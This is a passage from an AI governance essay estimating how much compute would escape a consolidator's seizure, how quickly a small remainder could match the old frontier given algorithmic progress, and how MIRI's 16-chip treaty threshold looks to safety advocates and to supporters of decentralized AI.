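A home computer can keep running a saved model whatever a consolidator does with the rest of the world's chips. Whether that would limit the consolidator's power depends on what people want the compute for. In a race, a market or a war, each side's compute matters in comparison with the other's, so a side with a twentieth of the compute stays behind. Other uses need only a fixed amount of compute. Once a machine can run a capable model, its owner can use the model for good or harm, however many chips anyone else has.

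### How much would be left

The table gives rough inputs for the seizable-share formula, based on the evidence so far. It assumes that the consolidator has authority in every country. In each cell, the first number is the fraction of the tier's compute that the consolidator takes, and the second is the tier's share of all useful compute.

| Tier | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
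| Large data centers | 85% of 70% | 95% of 79% | 99% of 88% |
| Middle tier | 30% of 23% | 60% of 16% | 90% of 10% |
| Consumer devices | 0% of 7% | 35% of 5% | 70% of 2% |
| Seized | 66% | 86% | 97.5% |
| Left over | 34% | 14% | 2.5% |
| Left over, in H100-equivalents | 18 million | 7 million | 1.3 million |

The weights come from the earlier estimates that the middle tier has 10–25% of data center compute and consumer devices have 2–7% of the useful total. For consumer devices, the low case matches the MIRI plan, which leaves home hardware alone, and the high case matches the German order to surrender radios. The middle tier is harder to estimate. China's mining ban cut the country's hashrate by roughly half, but many of the missing machines had gone abroad, so a seizure could capture less than half. With meter data and compulsory registration, it could also capture much more. No government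 has tried to take over all of a country's large data centers, so the fractions for those are guesses.

Changing one part of the middle case at a time shows which inputs matter most.

| What changes | From | To | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Whole world | United States only | 14% to 35% |
| Middle tier's size and fraction taken, together | Small, 90% taken | Large, 30% taken | 8% to 23% |
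| Fraction of large data centers taken | 99% | 85% | 10% to 22% |
| Fraction of middle tier taken | 90% | 30% | 9% to 18% |
| Middle tier's share of data center compute | 10% | 25% | 11% to 16% |
| Fraction of consumer devices taken | 70% | 0% | 12% to 15% |

The answer depends most on which territory the seizure covers, because a US government acting only within its borders would miss even ordinary, unhidden data centers in other countries.

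Within the consolidator's own territory, the middle tier is the biggest source of uncertainty. Large data centers contribute almost as much, but only because the low case assumes that 15% of their compute escapes seizure, which seems pessimistic for a government acting at home. If the government seized at least 95%, the range for large data centers would shrink to about three percentage points. Better data on small clusters would therefore improve the estimate more than better data on gaming cards.

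The examples below use a remainder of 5%, between the middle and high cases. That is about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025 for its research and for serving around a billion people. Epoch AI says that a lab with one million of these could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. But a lab has its chips in large clusters, while the remainder would be scattered.

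### When only the ratio matters

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how a small developer can improve every year without catching up. Better chips and algorithms let more people reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and raise the level everyone can reach with the same budget (the performance effect). Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data. The leader benefits from the same advances, so by the time a small developer reaches the leader's old level, the leader has advanced further. In zero-sum contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, even a slight lead can bring most of the reward.

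*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) has a model that shows what a twentieth of the compute could mean in a research race. In the model, the pace of progress is

$$\phi(F) \times (xK)^{1/2}$$

where $K$ is a developer's compute, $x$ is the share it spends on research, and $\phi(F)$ is how much a model of ability $F$ helps with the research. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the pace. If the consolidator has 95% of the compute, it has 19 times as much as the remainder, and at equal ability its research goes about 4.4 times as fast.

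The gap then widens because better AI speeds up research. The model's scale runs from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts, and research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the top as at the bottom. A leader whose compute doubles every six months gets from bottom to top in about 18 months. By the same equation, a group that starts with 5% of the compute and can't add any takes about 12 years. The square root is an assumption, and the calculation treats the remainder as one well-organized laboratory that learns nothing from the leader.

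Chinese companies are the closest real example of a side with a twentieth of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that they owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, though customs records suggest that about 10% of recent compute went to China. Yet many of the best open-weight models, which trail the frontier by only a few months, are Chinese.

This is a problem for a strict version of the ratio view. But Chinese developers can read published research, rent chips abroad and train on the answers of American models, and a consolidator could cut off most of this access. Chinese developers also have large clusters, which a successful seizure would have taken. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead even if decentralized training improves, since those companies can adopt any useful method it produces.

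### When a fixed amount is enough

A frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Those few chips are enough to translate a document or find the bugs in a program, however many chips the consolidator has in its data centers.

Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. More compute improves it almost not at all, so small users can catch up completely. Most tasks that people now give to language models probably have a higher ceiling, but many everyday ones must reach a point where a better model is no more useful.

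It can be hard to tell which uses need only a fixed amount of compute. A dissident can write a pamphlet with a model on a home computer, and a better model elsewhere doesn't make the pamphlet worse. But distributing it is a contest with the state if the state has enough compute to read everyone's messages. Local defense is similar. A hospital could check its own software for security flaws with a few chips, but an attacker with a stronger model might find flaws the hospital missed. Pilz and colleagues point out that even where models have reached a performance ceiling, an owner of a large amount of compute can still run more copies of them, and run them faster.

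The same reasoning applies to harm, which depends on whether attack is easier than defense. If a consolidator could use its better models to block attacks by weaker ones, its lead would protect people. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity but might not in biology. They also note that not every dangerous capability needs a large model. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in under two hours at the speed assumed in the MIRI treaty. Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive technology can keep up, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, a small remainder of compute could be very dangerous even if it had no chance of catching up.

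### How soon the remainder could match the old frontier

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a group with a share $s$ of the compute reaches the ability that the whole had at the seizure after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

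This assumes that the group can train as efficiently as the old leaders did and spends the same share of its compute on its largest run.

Estimates of $g$ vary widely. The MIRI treaty uses a threefold fall per year in the compute needed, based on a 2024 study of language models up to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the same research for a halving every 8.4 months, which is slightly slower. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold per year.

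Newer studies that include later stages of training give higher estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability for 179 models. Comparing models of similar ability gave a central estimate of about tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models that reached a given ability with less compute than any earlier model. It estimates a rate of 16- to 60-fold and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year.

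Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The table shows the waiting time for a 5% remainder at several rates. The last column is for a group that can pool only enough compute for a run a thousandth the size of the old leaders' runs, about the gap between Covenant-72B and Grok 4.

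| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with 5% of the compute | Wait with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 4.7 years | 10.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 20-fold | 1.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |

A group cut off from the leader should probably expect one of the slower rates, partly because it could distill only the models it had saved. Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI mentions an early case, DistilBERT, that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed 3% of its training compute. Distilling saved models would help the group approach the old frontier but not pass it. The group would also lose access to the leader's research. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the leading developers had already become reluctant to publish their methods.

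The other reason is that some improvements work much better with more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones.

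Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses their results to estimate that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP since 2017, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months (the table's 1.9-fold rate), with nearly all of the gain coming from the transformer. The evidence is thin, since the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP and the largest runs today use hundreds of millions of times more. Still, twofold to threefold a year seems the most sensible assumption for an isolated remainder. At that rate, its owners would take about three to four years to match the old frontier if they could pool all their compute. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years, so some of the hardware would fail before then.

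Even if people outside the consolidator's control caught up with the frontier as it stood at the seizure, several years of training would have gained them only a few months of progress, because the best open-weight models they had saved would already be that close. Algorithmic progress matters more to them if it takes them past that point or lets models run on less compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures such efficiency gains from the falling prices of open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts gains of this kind at about threefold a year. At that rate, after 2.7 years the 5% remainder could run as many copies of a model of fixed ability as all the world's chips could at the seizure, provided that someone kept producing the more efficient models.

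### The leader keeps moving

If both sides improved their methods at the same rate and neither added chips, the remainder would always be $t$ years behind. But the consolidator would probably control the chip factories. If its compute grows by a factor of $h$ each year and the remainder's stays the same, then $T$ years after the seizure the remainder is behind by

$$\frac{T \ln h + \ln 20}{\ln g + \ln h} \text{ years}$$

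once it has matched the old frontier. With threefold algorithmic progress and the recent 2.6-fold growth in compute, the lag is 2.7 years when the remainder first reaches that point. It is 3.8 years after five years and 6.1 years after ten. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag, but it still grows for as long as only one side can get new chips.

A research ban would change both sides' prospects, depending on whom it bound. The MIRI treaty's ban would apply to everyone, including the states that enforced it. Scher and colleagues call such a ban "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary for three reasons. First, the compute needed falls steadily, which would undermine the 16-chip threshold. Second, progress can come in jumps, such as the transformer, which by one estimate was worth about two years of normal progress. Third, someone might find a kind of AI that needs far less compute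 than today's.

Forethought argues that the first reason is weaker than MIRI assumed. If most past gains depended on larger training runs, then capping the size of those runs would also slow algorithmic progress, and there would be less need to ban research. This doesn't affect the other two reasons, and Forethought is uncertain how far the pattern extends beyond the first stage of training.

A consolidator seeking power would more likely ban research by others and continue its own. If the ban slowed the remainder's progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the wait to match the old frontier would rise from 2.7 to 7.4 years. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so a state could watch many of them. But Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the work. Someone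 who had saved such a model could continue the research in private, though they would still need compute for experiments.

### Two views of the same sixteen chips

The MIRI treaty's threshold of 16 H100s is a useful test because people with very different aims could accept it. Scher and colleagues would leave sets of that size unmonitored because training on them "probably poses minimal risk". Models trained with as much compute as 16 H100s can supply in a week have so far been harmless. Scher and colleagues want to prevent the training of a new, much more capable model, and 16 chips would be too slow for that.

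Supporters of decentralized AI care more about what people can run than about what they can train. Kryś and colleagues describe their goals as wider access to AI and a counterweight to the hyperscalers, with models that the public owns collectively. Sixteen H100s can run a very large open-weight model, and no company can withdraw a model that its users have saved. This is compatible with MIRI's claim, which is about training new models. A machine too weak to threaten the treaty can still guarantee its owner private access to a good model, but that doesn't mean the owner could compete with a consolidator.

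*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that governments should assume they don't control AI, and that pretending otherwise would lead to something like the "War on Drugs" and drive much of the development out of sight. Its main example is a developer who splits a training run among several data centers to stay under a legal threshold. It describes training on millions of personal devices as unlikely. The argument is therefore more relevant to the middle tier than to gaming cards, and it fits what happened to Bitcoin mining in China.

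Writers who worry about lasting concentrations of power disagree about how much dispersed AI would help. Kryś and colleagues cite work by Kulveit and colleagues, and by Laine and Drago, to support the idea that wide access could protect people and countries from losing their economic and political power. Part of this protection takes a fixed amount of compute, regardless of how much others have, because a person with their own model doesn't depend on a provider for information or advice. The economic protection seems to depend more on how that model compares with others. If a consolidator's AI could do a worker's job better and more cheaply, a weaker model at home wouldn't restore the worker's bargaining power.

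Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures for several kinds of risk, and two of these futures show the trade-off. If the US government takes control of AI development, they consider the risk of a harmful and permanent political order high and the risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists low. If private companies continue with little regulation, they rate the first risk medium and the second high. Scher and colleagues don't treat scattered chips as much of a safeguard. They fear that whoever built a superintelligence that obeyed them, possibly as few as one to ten people, would have unrivaled power. A few million old chips would probably do little to counter that power.

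MIRI's tolerance of small clusters also depends on nobody having trained a catastrophically dangerous model yet. Barnett writes that if such a model existed, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it, and he thinks it very likely that an unmonitored cluster could run it. MIRI would then want to find even sixteen chips in a private basement, and supporters of decentralized AI would still have the same reason to keep them there.
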